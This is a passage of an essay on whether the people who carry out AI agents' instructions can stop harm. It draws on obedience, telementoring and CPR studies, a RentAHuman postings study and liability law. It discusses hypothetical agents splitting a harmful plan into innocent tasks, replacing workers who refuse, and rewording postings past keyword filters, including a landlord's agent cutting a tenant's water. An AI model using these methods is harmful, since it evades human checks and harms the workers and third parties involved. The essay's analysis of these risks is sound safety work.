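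People were much more obedient in an apparent emergency. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit they had never used, though they could also have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the route they knew. They may have trusted the university to keep them safe, just as someone carrying out an AI's instructions might trust the company that runs it.

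In the experiment with the security chatbot, participants distrusted 17 pieces of bad advice from the language model but avoided the wrong setting in only 14 tasks, so they must have followed at least three pieces of advice that they distrusted. The chatbot had no authority over them and did not pressure them, but it was the only help they had in finishing the task.

Programmers who use AI agents provide far more data, although they approve actions rather than carry them out. Many of these agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests. This doesn't necessarily mean that they are careless, because if 99% of the requests are harmless, a careful user would approve more than 93%. It would be worrying if users approved harmful requests at nearly the same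 rate as harmless ones, but the 93% figure combines the two.

As users gain experience, they also stop wanting the agent to ask before it acts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped checking every step and started watching for problems, which is sensible for someone who can read the code. A courier on his fiftieth harmless errand will probably relax in the same way, but he can't see what the agent is doing between errands.

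### Quality and cost

Many people took the less unpleasant option, which explains a good part of why the nurses obeyed a bad order and many callers declined a good one, and does so more simply than poor judgment would. For the nurses, obeying meant walking down the ward with a pill, and refusing meant an argument with an angry doctor. For a caller, obeying can mean dragging a heavy relative off a bed and pressing on their chest until the ambulance comes, and the dispatcher can't do anything to someone who refuses.

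A person may refuse an instruction because they think it is wrong or because it is hard or unpleasant to carry out. When a caller tells an emergency dispatcher "He's too heavy", "I can't bear to" or "the line is terrible", the objection is about difficulty or whether the instruction can be followed at all. The caller would say the same even if the dispatcher had got the diagnosis wrong. "It's too late" and "she wouldn't want this" are objections to the instruction itself, and even when mistaken they give the dispatcher a reason to reconsider. If good and bad instructions are equally unpleasant, an executor who refuses only because of the unpleasantness has a d′ of about 0, meaning that their refusals barely distinguish good instructions from bad ones.

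If harmful instructions are easier to carry out than legitimate ones, a worker who refuses dirty or tiring jobs will do worse than chance at stopping harm. A harmful job might be closing a stopcock, which takes a minute, or moving a parcel, which takes an afternoon. Legitimate jobs include clearing drains and carrying furniture upstairs, so most of the work this person refuses will be legitimate. A director with a harmful purpose can also keep each step easy and make refusing harder, most obviously by withholding pay.

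Self-interest sometimes protects the public. When an instruction endangers the person carrying it out as well as others, that person has a selfish reason to refuse, and people presumably notice a threat to themselves more readily than one to a stranger. The man at the cabinet is more likely to stop if handling a cable might electrocute him than if it would cut off a hospital.

Combining the figures in these studies into a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for executors in general would give a meaningless result. Hofling's nurses refused about 5% of bad orders, and callers in Israel declined about 23.5% of instructions that were nearly all good. Together these give a d′ of about −1, which would mean that people are more likely to follow bad instructions than good ones. But the nurses and callers differ in country, decade, training and task, so the difference between their refusal rates can't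 be attributed to the quality of the instructions.

Even figures from the same kind of work give inconsistent results. Imbriaco and colleagues describe a study in Singapore of patients whom dispatchers had wrongly judged to be in cardiac arrest. In 52.7% of those cases the call went on to CPR. The other 47.3% isn't really a hit rate, since some of those patients may have woken up, or the dispatcher may have realised the mistake. If it is treated as one, it gives a d′ of about 0.65 when paired with the Israeli figure, and slightly below zero when paired with the 50.3% at the top of the range. Acceptance also varies widely between places, from 47.7% in public spaces in one Taiwanese study to 95.4% in a study in Pakistan.

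To measure both rates properly, researchers would have to give the same people right and wrong instructions of about equal difficulty, record what they did with each, and ask those who refused why they refused.

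## What is lost between director and executor

An executor can only accept or refuse an instruction as he understands it, which may not be how the director meant it. A remote director often learns what happened only from what the executor says. So either can misunderstand the other, even when both are honest and careful.

### How people check that they understand each other

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define *grounding* as the process by which two people establish that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their purpose. The listener has to give some evidence of having understood, such as a nod, a fitting answer or continued attention. In one of their examples, an expert is helping a novice assemble a pump. The expert describes a spout, "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", and waits for an "Okay" before explaining where it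 goes.

Clark and Brennan also distinguish hearing from understanding. A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice but miss the words, may hear every word correctly but not know what the speaker meant, or may understand. A speaker who is far away has trouble telling the last two apart, and the listener may not be able to either. A five-year-old learning a game can be sure he has understood while his father still has serious doubts.

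*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) measured how much it helps if the director can see the work. A student director described ten Lego models, one at a time, to a student builder who couldn't see them. In 14 pairs the director could see the builder's blocks, and in another 14 a low barrier hid them. Ten more directors recorded instructions that builders listened to later.

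Pairs took 90 seconds per model when the director could see the blocks and 194 seconds when the director couldn't. They were about equally accurate, with mistakes in 5 of 140 models and 7 of 140, so talking made up for the blocked view. Builders whose blocks were in view often held a block above the spot where they thought it belonged and waited for a yes or no. The other builders had to describe the spot in words and ask if it was right.

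Of the models built from recorded instructions, 39% had a mistake. Every model built from the worst recording was wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, nine of his ten models were wrong too. The mistakes evidently came more from the instructions than from the builders.

An AI agent that posts a written job and waits for the worker to write "done" is in much the same position as the directors who made recordings. It can word its instructions more carefully than a student speaking without preparation, and Clark and Krych point out that professional writers manage without immediate feedback. But the agent has to guess in advance what the worker will find confusing.

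### What a remote director cannot do

A mentor in the operating theatre can take the instruments from a trainee. *Understanding Takeovers and Telestration in Laparoscopic Surgery to Inform Telementoring System Design* (2024) used interviews and workshops with six experienced surgeons and one senior resident to explore why mentors do this in keyhole surgery. Mentors took over partly to show the trainee something and partly to find something out. The participants then judged how far a remote mentor could achieve the same things by speaking, pointing and drawing on the shared video.

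| What the mentor wants to do | Whether speech, pointing and drawing are enough |
|---|---|
| Show where to cut or grip something visible | Yes |
| Show which way to pull tissue | Yes, with an arrow |
| Show the way to something hidden inside tissue | Only roughly |
| Show how hard to pull or press | No |
| Show a movement that combines several motions | No |
| Feel whether tissue is abnormally stiff | No |
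| Find out what is stopping the trainee from doing as asked | No |

Even precise-sounding words can be ambiguous. Mentors often tell trainees to hold an instrument "perpendicular" to a blood vessel, but it can point in many directions and still be perpendicular. Mentors also cannot always rely on the trainee's answers. One participant said it would be hard to fully trust a trainee's report that tissue was stiff, because it takes experience to know how stiff it should be.

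Taking over also helps mentors catch their own mistakes, because they can feel a movement going wrong and stop early. Another participant worried that a trainee given a wrong instruction remotely might carry it too far before the mentor could intervene. These are the opinions of seven people, two of whom worked closely with the researchers, and none had used such drawing tools to mentor remotely in ordinary keyhole surgery. But they give a good reason not to generalise too far from Lego, because tissues look alike and can tear, while coloured blocks are easy to name and take hardly any force to handle.

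A slow connection makes it harder still to step in. In the pilot study *Impact of Time Delay on Simulated Operative Video Telementoring* (Kamine, Smith and Fernandez, 2022), five blindfolded surgical residents played Operation, a board game in which players lift small pieces out of a cartoon patient and a buzzer sounds if they touch the edge. A mentor guided each resident for ten minutes in person, then for ten minutes over video with a delay of about 0.7 seconds.

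The residents removed an average of 3.0 pieces with the mentor in the room and 1.6 over the link. They set off the buzzer about five times in each session, so they made nearly twice as many errors per piece over the link. The mentor's rating of the mental demand more than doubled, but the residents' ratings of their workload didn't change significantly. The person receiving the guidance may therefore not realise how much harder it has become to give. The delay may not be the only cause, because the mentor also had to work from a fixed camera. However, the remote session always came second, so practice may have made the difference between the sessions smaller.

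A remote mentor can still help. In *Communication Patterns in Remote, Interactive Surgical Training*, Shah, Shalin and colleagues (2019) had 28 surgeons perform four uncommon trauma procedures with a remote mentor, with a video or with no aid. The surgeons with a mentor performed best in the two procedures analysed, both of which relieve dangerous pressure in a limb. Having a mentor also made the surgeons talk more about the state of the procedure, which is the information a distant director most needs.

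Hampton, Brindley and colleagues, in *Strategies to improve communication in telementoring in acute care coordination*, reviewed 56 studies of how remote mentors and clinicians communicate. Forty-one were about dispatchers who guide callers through CPR, where short, standard scripts improved how well the callers performed it. The theme of the nine trauma care studies was instead that mentors need to understand the limitations of the people they guide and of the place where those people are working. A script works well for cardiac arrest because the required actions are nearly always the same, which an agent can't assume when it sends a stranger into an unfamiliar basement.

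### One ambiguous word

Suppose a pipe really has burst in Flat A, and the agent that manages the building only wants to stop the flood. The two stopcocks are on pipes in the middle of the basement. The agent's plan shows Flat A's stopcock on the left, as seen from the street door. The handyman has come in from the yard and is facing the stopcocks from the other side, so Flat A's is on his right.

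The agent tells the handyman to close the left stopcock. He closes the one on his left, which feeds Flat B, and reports, "The left one's closed." The agent concludes that Flat A's water is off. When the tenant of Flat A writes that water is still pouring in, the agent concludes that the old valve hasn't shut properly and tells the handyman to make sure it's tight. He doesn't know how tight a stopcock should be, so he uses a wrench and breaks the spindle. Flat B now has no water until somebody replaces the valve, and Flat A is still flooding.

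The first mistake is hard to classify as an execution error or an instruction error, because the instruction was right when viewed from the street door and the handyman followed it correctly from his position in the yard. His report was true as he meant it, but the agent took it to mean something false. Clark and Brennan note that such faults tend to snowball, because a failure to understand one remark undermines the next. The agent's second instruction would have been fairly sensible if it had been right about the valve.

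The tenant's message was the only evidence that hadn't come through the handyman, and the agent explained it away. It could instead have asked whether Flat B had lost its water. It could also have described the valve as "the one nearer the street door", because "left" depends on where a person stands. Concrete wording seems to help in CPR too. In *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, novices often put their hands in the wrong place, and they appeared to do better when told, for example, to kneel beside the chest and keep their arms vertical.

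### When the caller says the patient is breathing

Ambulance dispatchers often have to act on false reports from callers who believe them. A patient may still gasp for several minutes after the heart stops. This gasping, called agonal breathing, doesn't keep the patient alive, but an untrained caller can mistake it for ordinary breathing. According to the review *Telephone-assisted CPR*, up to 45% of patients in cardiac arrest are gasping at the time of the call. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in over 92% of cases where the patient wasn't breathing at all, but in only 23% of cases with gasping.

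*Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* describes a call in which the caller said that an unconscious man was breathing. The dispatcher asked the caller to check whether the man's chest was moving, and the caller said it was. When the dispatcher asked whether it was moving properly, the caller replied, "I would think so", and the dispatcher stopped following the steps for cardiac arrest. The follow-up questions were sensible, but the answers came from the same person who had made the original mistake.

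Dispatchers interviewed for studies in the review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* said that they trust a caller's description of breathing until something proves it wrong. Call-handlers in *All sorts of colours of emotions* said that they sometimes hear that proof themselves, when a caller insists the patient is breathing but there are gasps in the background. Doubting the caller takes experience, and one relatively new call-handler said that callers could easily persuade a beginner. An AI that receives only typed messages would miss the gasps.

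*Can video mobile phones improve CPR quality when used for dispatcher assistance* (Bolle, Scholl and Gilbert, 2009) describes a simulation that made it possible to compare what callers believed with what was true. Sixty groups of three Norwegian high-school students treated a manikin in cardiac arrest for ten minutes, with help from an experienced nurse dispatcher. Half of the groups had an ordinary telephone call and half a video call. The manikin recorded every chest compression and breath.

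Five groups gave no compressions or breaths because they thought the manikin was breathing. The dispatcher accepted this and helped them put it in the recovery position, which is meant for unconscious people who can breathe. The real calls went wrong in the same way, though it may be easier to imagine breath in a manikin than in a person. Nobody in these groups disobeyed, and the dispatcher's advice would have been correct for a breathing patient. Neither the students nor the dispatcher intended to leave a patient in cardiac arrest untreated, but they did.

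An executor may also lie in his report. A worker who gets paid when he writes "done" has a reason to write it early. Another might doubt an instruction to close a valve but want to avoid an argument, so he leaves it open and says he closed it. That would stop a harmful step, but the agent would have no record of his objection and would plan the next step as though the valve were closed.

### Reading an order back

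Hospitals use a *read-back* to catch misheard orders: the executor repeats an instruction so that the director can confirm or correct it. The whole exchange, from instruction to confirmation, is called *closed-loop communication*. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) recommends that whoever takes a spoken order write it down in full before reading it back.

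The same guidance describes two cases in which a nurse misheard a spoken order and didn't repeat it back. One nurse heard 2 mg of morphine as 10 mg, and the patient stopped breathing after the injection. The other heard 5 mg of an antibiotic for a premature baby as 500 mg. Making up that dose took seven vials of the adult-strength drug, but nobody questioned it. The baby's kidneys continued to work normally. If either nurse had repeated the number, the doctor would very probably have corrected it.

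Doctors at Cincinnati Children's Hospital tested read-back on their ward rounds, where a senior doctor gives orders aloud and a resident types them into a computer. Without read-back, 9.1% of 70 orders contained an error, though most of these wouldn't have harmed the patient. When the residents read the orders back, there were no errors in 75. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, but this is a large improvement, and read-back adds only seconds.

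Repeating an instruction shows only that the executor heard the words. The handyman could have said "closing the left stopcock" and the agent would have replied "correct" because the words matched, even though they meant different valves. A better test is to have the executor describe what he is about to do in his own terms, or point to what he is about to act on.

Read-back also does not show that the instruction is sound. The Pennsylvania guidance describes a doctor who ordered Zosyn, an antibiotic, for a patient with a documented allergy to penicillin. Neither the doctor nor the nurse knew that Zosyn is a type of penicillin, so a perfect read-back would have confirmed the order. The hospital's pharmacy staff had gone home for the night and recognised the problem the next day, after the patient had received two doses without harm. Similarly, if a nurse in Hofling's experiment had read back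 "20 mg of Astroten", Dr Smith would have confirmed it.

If the purpose is harmful, read-back helps the director. The agent trying to drive out the tenant of Flat A also needs the handyman to close the right valve, and a read-back makes him less likely to close the wrong one.

The Pennsylvania guidance also recommends stating what a drug is for. Drugs with similar names usually treat different conditions, so a nurse who knows the purpose may notice that she has misheard. One nurse mistook clonidine, which lowers blood pressure, for Klonopin, a sedative that doctors prescribe for seizures. The handyman would benefit in the same way from hearing "close the left stopcock, to cut off Flat A", because he could follow the pipe or look for a label. This depends on the director telling the truth about the purpose.

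Reports, like orders, need to be read back. A nurse in Pennsylvania heard a student say that a patient's blood sugar was 257 when it was 157, and gave three times the correct amount of insulin. Short acknowledgements can also mislead. A researcher's web page, *knowledge sharing in surgical telementoring*, describes an experiment in which remote surgeons made more explicit acknowledgements than surgeons in the same room. These acknowledgements created ambiguity, and local surgeons went ahead before they understood enough. They may have taken "okay" to mean "go on" when it only meant "I heard you".

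### What a log leaves out and a camera adds

Spoken hospital orders often leave no record except in the memories of the people involved. An AI agent can keep every message, so it is much easier to establish what it told somebody to do. But in the basement, the log would show an instruction to close the left stopcock, a confirmation and an instruction to tighten it. An investigator who read the log without visiting the building would probably conclude that the valve was faulty. Similarly, a transcript of the five failed calls in Norway would describe a breathing patient whom three students had correctly laid on their side, and somebody who read only that would probably not realise that the patient was in cardiac arrest.

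Tests of AI directors can have the same gap. Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* describes a test of popular AI models against checklists of the instructions that good CPR guidance should include. The models did well on the basic steps but left out some elements of high-quality resuscitation. These checklists measure what the AI tells a caller to do, but the caller may do something else.

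Live video lets the director see some of what the executor does. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* define telementoring as guidance through both images and sound, and require the local hospital to let the mentor see the surgical environment. In the earlier trial with US Navy corpsmen, more of them succeeded when the surgeon could see the work.

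The evidence from emergency calls is less impressive. In the Norwegian trial, the video groups left the manikin without compressions for a median of 303 seconds out of 600, compared with 331 for the audio groups. This small gain may not have come from the pictures, because only the video groups used a loudspeaker, which let all three students hear the dispatcher. Compression depth and rate were about the same, but the comparison left out the five groups that never started, four of which had audio calls. Video may do more to correct a false belief about the patient than to improve technique, although four groups to one could easily be chance. The pictures were also very poor by current standards, and the dispatchers had no training in using them.

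Later research suggests that video shows position better than force. The review *Video livestreaming from medical emergency callers' smartphones to emergency medical dispatch centres* describes an Israeli simulation in which callers followed a protocol for filming CPR. They kept their hands in the right place longer than callers on an ordinary telephone did, but the depth and rate of their compressions were no better. In *Influence of professional background on assessment of simulated cardiopulmonary resuscitation videos*, people assessing recorded CPR were less likely to recognise some faults than others, including compressions that were too deep or didn't let the chest rise fully. This fits the surgeons' view that a remote mentor can't judge force well from a picture.

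A camera also shows only what somebody points it at. *Interprofessional team training via telemedicine in medical and nursing education* describes a simulated emergency in which medical students who joined by video could see only the backs of the colleagues treating the patient. In the basement, a close-up of the handyman's hand would show the agent that he had turned a valve, but not which of two identical valves it was. The agent would have to ask him to step back and film the pipes and the street door.

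Video also makes false reports harder, including well-meant ones. The handyman with doubts could no longer say "done" and leave the valve open. To stop the agent, he would have to refuse openly or switch off the camera.

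## Harm that no single task reveals

If the landlord wants the tenant of Flat A out, better communication would not help her, and neither would a more skilled or braver handyman. But the handyman could at least discover the truth by knocking on her door. When an agent divides a project among several people, they may have no similar way to discover the harm, because each task is harmless and only the combination causes harm.

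### A party nobody could recognise

In a deliberately trivial example, a school caretaker is retiring and has told his colleagues that he doesn't want a party. One of them thinks he will enjoy it once it starts, and asks an AI agent to arrange one. The agent hires five people. One collects a large flat box from a bakery and leaves it at the school office. Another has a print shop enlarge an old photograph. A third delivers forty folding chairs, a fourth tunes the piano in the hall, and a fifth drops off a crate of glasses.

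All five jobs are legal, and the agent has described each one accurately. Skill doesn't help a worker see what the jobs are for, since even an excellent piano tuner learns only that somebody wants the piano in tune. But a person who did all five would probably guess by the third that they were for a party, and might ask who the party was for and whether that person wanted one.

The agent can divide the work this way without trying to hide anything. It hires a tuner for the piano and a van driver for the chairs because these are different jobs. Suppose a worker would need at least three of the five jobs to recognise the party, and the agent gives each job to one of 20 workers at random. The chance that at least one worker gets three or more is about 2%, so ordinary division of labour would nearly always keep the party secret from the workers.

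People have always been able to divide work like this. Krook compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character to know the whole plan. But an AI can divide the work much faster. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, points out that a machine can generate hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write one email.

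Krook also considers agents that pass parts of a goal to other agents, which then hire people. The agent that hires the piano tuner might have no more information than he does. If he asked what the job was for, it could truthfully answer that the hall needed a tuned piano.

### What people advertise on RentAHuman

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined the 303 postings publicly visible on the hiring platform RentAHuman on February 20, 2026, about two weeks after its launch. Ninety-nine of them (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone filling in a web form. The platform still labelled 300 of the 303 as posted by a human, including all 99 of these. Workers saw only the task and had no reliable way to tell who or what was hiring them, or why. The median posting paid $25 per worker and drew 29 applications.

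Two researchers independently read every posting and sorted the ones they considered abusive into six classes. The last column of this table gives rough judgements based on the study's descriptions.

| Kind of abuse | Postings | Could a worker tell from the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | Usually not |
| Account and credential fraud | 8 | Often |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Yes |
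| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | Sometimes |
| Posing as somebody else | 4 | Yes |
| Getting round a login check | 1 | Probably |

These add up to 35, but elsewhere the paper counts 51 abusive postings, so the share is either about 12% or about 17%.

The abuse in many of these postings is recognizable from the wording, but the researchers had only the wording to go on, so they could count only the abuse it revealed. Their count therefore doesn't show how often workers would notice a harmful purpose. The researchers would have judged all five jobs for the caretaker's party harmless, and the handyman's too. The number of postings with a well-hidden harmful purpose could have been zero or several dozen, and the researchers couldn't tell which from the wording.

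The wording can also make a job look worse than it is. One account, under the name "Clawdia", wanted somebody to meet a man called David outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand him a cold Pepsi. Krook quotes this posting in a passage about users who want material for memes. Both security researchers marked it as security-relevant, with some reason, since it shows that software can send a stranger to a particular person at a particular minute. But the request was quite possibly harmless. Two researchers who had all 303 postings couldn't settle this, so a worker who sees only one has little chance of doing so.

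The researchers also tested whether simple filters would have caught the abuse. Seven rules, mostly based on keywords, flagged all 51 postings they considered abusive and one other, a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. These figures surely overstate the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same postings. They also accept that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording. Screening still seems worth having, since it is cheap and RentAHuman apparently had none at the time. But a filter that reads one posting at a time, like a worker who is given only one task, would miss harm that depends on several tasks together, and would let the piano tuner's job through.

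The study can't show that an AI intended any of this. A person can post through a programmatic channel, and an AI that posts may have a person approving each step. Some of the accounts were certainly automated to some degree. One posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some postings gave workers an address for their results that worked only on the poster's computer. But a short script could do either of these things, and so could an agent with plans of its own. The researchers say they have direct evidence of people using automation for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of agents pursuing goals nobody approved.

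Later reporting suggests that the marketplace is smaller, and driven more by humans, than it first appeared. In *Hire a human*, an El País article, Pérez Colomé (2026) calls its success "symbolic for now". The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told him that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. Iman YeckehZaare, an MIT researcher, examined 779 listings and found 676 labelled as human and 72 as coming from an agent or bot, although nobody outside the company can check the labels. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but an artist who wanted to try the site had posted the advertisement.

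Little of the advertised work seems to get done. In February, workers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places offered in the 303 postings. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that is the number of people who signed up, and most of them may never have had a job through it.

Pérez Colomé describes a listing in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. Somebody did the job, though the listing gave no reason for it. The purpose was probably innocent, perhaps an art project or a joke, but whoever accepted had no way of knowing. One case doesn't show that most people would do it, since those who read the listing and moved on left no record.

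### Replacing the people who refuse

Suppose a job does look wrong, and nearly everyone who applies for it would refuse after reading the details. On a marketplace, each refusal removes only one candidate. If 29 people apply and each independently refuses with probability 0.9, the chance that they all refuse is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05, so the job gets done about 95% of the time.

| Each applicant's chance of refusing | Chance that all 29 refuse |
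|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 540 million |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 75% |

The job would have an even chance of being stopped only if each applicant refused with a probability of nearly 98%. Replacing people who refuse lowers the chance that a refusal is effective, which is the last factor in the formula for stopping a bad instruction.

Soldiers and officials could restrain a ruler partly because he couldn't quickly replace them. The historical calculation, in which ten people with an 8% chance each of refusing had a 57% chance of stopping a plan between them, also assumes no replacements. If the director can choose from 29 applicants for each of the ten jobs, a job goes undone only when all 29 refuse, which at 8% each will almost never happen. Even if each applicant has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one job goes undone is only about 38%.

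Real applicants differ from the ones in this calculation in two ways, which pull in opposite directions.

Applicants aren't a random sample of people, because they have already read the advertisement and decided they want the job. In the February study, only about 5% or 9% of views led to an application, depending on which of the paper's two totals is used. Most of the other readers were probably uninterested, but some may have been put off by the task. The people most likely to refuse therefore tend not to apply, and a refusal rate of 90% among applicants looks much too high. Postings that should have made people suspicious still drew many applicants, including 87 for one that asked for new online accounts and 79 for the one about a login check.

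The applicants' decisions aren't independent either, because they all read the same words, and whatever alarms one of them will tend to alarm the others. In the extreme case, nine out of ten such postings alarm everybody and the tenth alarms nobody. Each applicant still refuses with probability 0.9, but the chance that all 29 refuse is 90% instead of 5%. The real chance must be somewhere between those two figures. Thousands of people might all refuse a plainly vile job, but many would accept one that was well disguised.

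Not every job gets 29 applicants. One posting in the study drew 7,815 and another drew eight. With eight applicants, the chance that all refuse rises to 43%. An agent that needs someone at a certain address tomorrow morning has fewer people to choose from than one whose job can be done remotely. Most of the February postings allowed remote work, so the figure of 29 probably overstates how easily an agent could replace the handyman.

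Some posters get the work done without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job that consisted of following an Instagram page by following it and sending a screenshot with the application. The page gained a follower, though nobody accepted the application or paid for the work.

The person carrying out an instruction can also be replaced by accident. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for lawyers from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, describes an English case from 1840 in which a mother gave her baby's nurse a vial of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse did not give it to the baby, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby the poison.

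### Who is guilty when the worker isn't

The mother was guilty of murder. The boy was an innocent agent, so the law treated his act as hers. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the same principle applies to a drug importer whose carrier doesn't know what is in the luggage. English law is similar, and vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains that a person who uses an innocent agent commits the offence as a principal, not an accomplice.

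The worker's own liability depends on what he knew. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, says that an accessory must intend to help and must know the facts that make the act criminal. The handyman meets neither condition. But a worker can be guilty without knowing the details. The guidance cites a man who led a car to an attack and was liable although he didn't know what form the attack would take. Krook thinks that someone who suspects a crime and deliberately doesn't ask could also be guilty.

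If the landlord tells his AI agent to drive the tenant out by cutting off her water, and doing so is a crime, he is as guilty as if he had closed the valve himself. Guilt is harder to assign when he says only that he wants the flat empty by March and the agent chooses the method. Innocent agency requires a person with a guilty mind behind the innocent one, but here the landlord didn't intend the crime, the handyman didn't know about it, and the agent isn't a person. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot foresee.

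Krook goes through five scenarios to show how large the gap is, asking in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on things like knowledge or intent, and nine are no. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine are for the AI, which no court can convict, and a victim needs only one of the four parties to be liable. But Krook may be too optimistic when he writes that a user could be liable for a larger crime that the user foresaw as a possible outcome. He relies on a 1985 case that the Supreme Court disowned in 2016, and according to the Crown Prosecution Service, foresight is now only evidence of intent.

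A JURIST commentary argues that the legal gap extends well beyond criminal law. It says contract and labour law were not written for AI agents that hire people, because no legal system recognises such an agent as a person. A worker who isn't paid may not know whether to sue the agent's developer, the account owner or the platform. It is also unclear whether he is an employee. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work tightly, and the commentary argues that an AI's exact instructions would strengthen a similar claim. These problems don't arise at Andon Market, where Andon Labs employs the staff.

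### Whether anybody has to pay

Someone may still be legally liable for the harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI. It concluded that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with most cases. *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the reasoning. An AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. But the person who used it may have been negligent, and some duties are "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty will probably be liable for harm done by an AI even if it was reasonable to use one.

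The statement also discusses harm to which several parties contributed. A court may hold them liable if each broke a duty of care, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. This wouldn't apply to the five people who prepared the caretaker's party, even though the task was divided among them, because none of them broke a duty. It might apply to a careless owner and a careless developer.

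Developers' liability is less clear. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen. An agent that hires people through a marketplace probably runs on a general-purpose model, so its owner seems easier to hold liable than the model's developer. Krook expects that once people commonly know that agents break the law in pursuit of a goal, owners will find it harder to claim they couldn't have foreseen it. He suggests treating owners like the keepers of dangerous animals, who are liable when an animal escapes whether or not they were at fault.

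In the eviction, the tenant has a fairly ordinary claim against the landlord, who agreed to provide a flat with running water. Under the contract, it hardly matters who turned the valve. The platform that supplied the handyman is also easy to find. Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, lists a San Francisco location, a named founder and a team of three. RentAHuman holds the payment until the hirer approves the work, so it presumably has records of who paid for what. JURIST raises the concern that platforms will disclaim responsibility in their terms of service. The tenant never agreed to those terms, so they presumably don't bind her, but she would still have to persuade a court that the platform owed her a duty.

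The claim that such a crime has no culprit is right only when the crime requires intent, the agent devised it, and the people involved didn't know. Even then, somebody will often owe compensation. However, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* isn't binding, and it says it covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately, so it can't close a gap in criminal law. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in 2025 of situations in which "no natural or legal person is liable", as PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports.

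All of this assumes that someone can find the owner. If the owner is anonymous or in a country that won't cooperate, the tenant's rights are of little use, and the only person everyone can find is the man recorded by the building's security camera.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Krook sees the same danger when the user is unknown, because the police would have "a strong incentive" to hold the worker responsible as the only identifiable party. The handyman was paid $25 for the job. Innocent agency might save him in court, but perhaps only after he had been arrested and had paid a lawyer.

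Some of Krook's proposals could make this worse. He would hold both workers and users strictly liable, meaning liable even without a guilty mind, for risks that are common knowledge. He also expects courts to develop a duty to check instructions from an AI. Such a duty makes sense where there is something to check, as when an agent asks a worker to accept a huge transfer of money. It might even lead workers to notice more by giving them a reason to ask questions. But the handyman in the basement would be punished for not knowing what was going on upstairs. If he responded by turning down more jobs of every kind, he would help with fewer evictions but also fix fewer burst pipes.

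### Liability comes after the harm

Liability can prevent harm only by influencing people who can foresee it. A landlord who knows he will pay for whatever his agent does has a good reason to forbid it to touch the water supply, and he can do so before it hires anyone. The same threat doesn't help the handyman prevent harm, because he can't see what he is supposed to avoid. Apart from fairness, this is a reason to place most of the liability on owners and developers.

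A landlord may be liable without overseeing anything. He might be on holiday when the agent hires the handyman, and not learn about the valve until the tenant's lawyer contacts him. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. It would be a similar mistake to treat a person's liability for an agent's errors as proof that someone is watching it.

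The same review points out that an AI's actions can harm people who neither delegated anything to it nor operated it, and argues that these people need their own ways to be notified, to object and to get a remedy. The tenant is one of them. She knows better than anyone that no pipe has burst in her flat, but nobody asks her. A court might award her compensation a year later, but by then she will probably have moved out, as the agent predicted.

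## Arrangements that make the executor a real check

A surgeon who gives bad advice over a video link can also injure someone. Hospitals manage that risk in advance, rather than leaving it to the courts, by deciding who may give the instructions, who may carry them out and who will be standing by. An AI agent that hires the first applicant for an errand takes none of these precautions, but its owner or the marketplace could adopt some of them.

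### How telementoring protects patients

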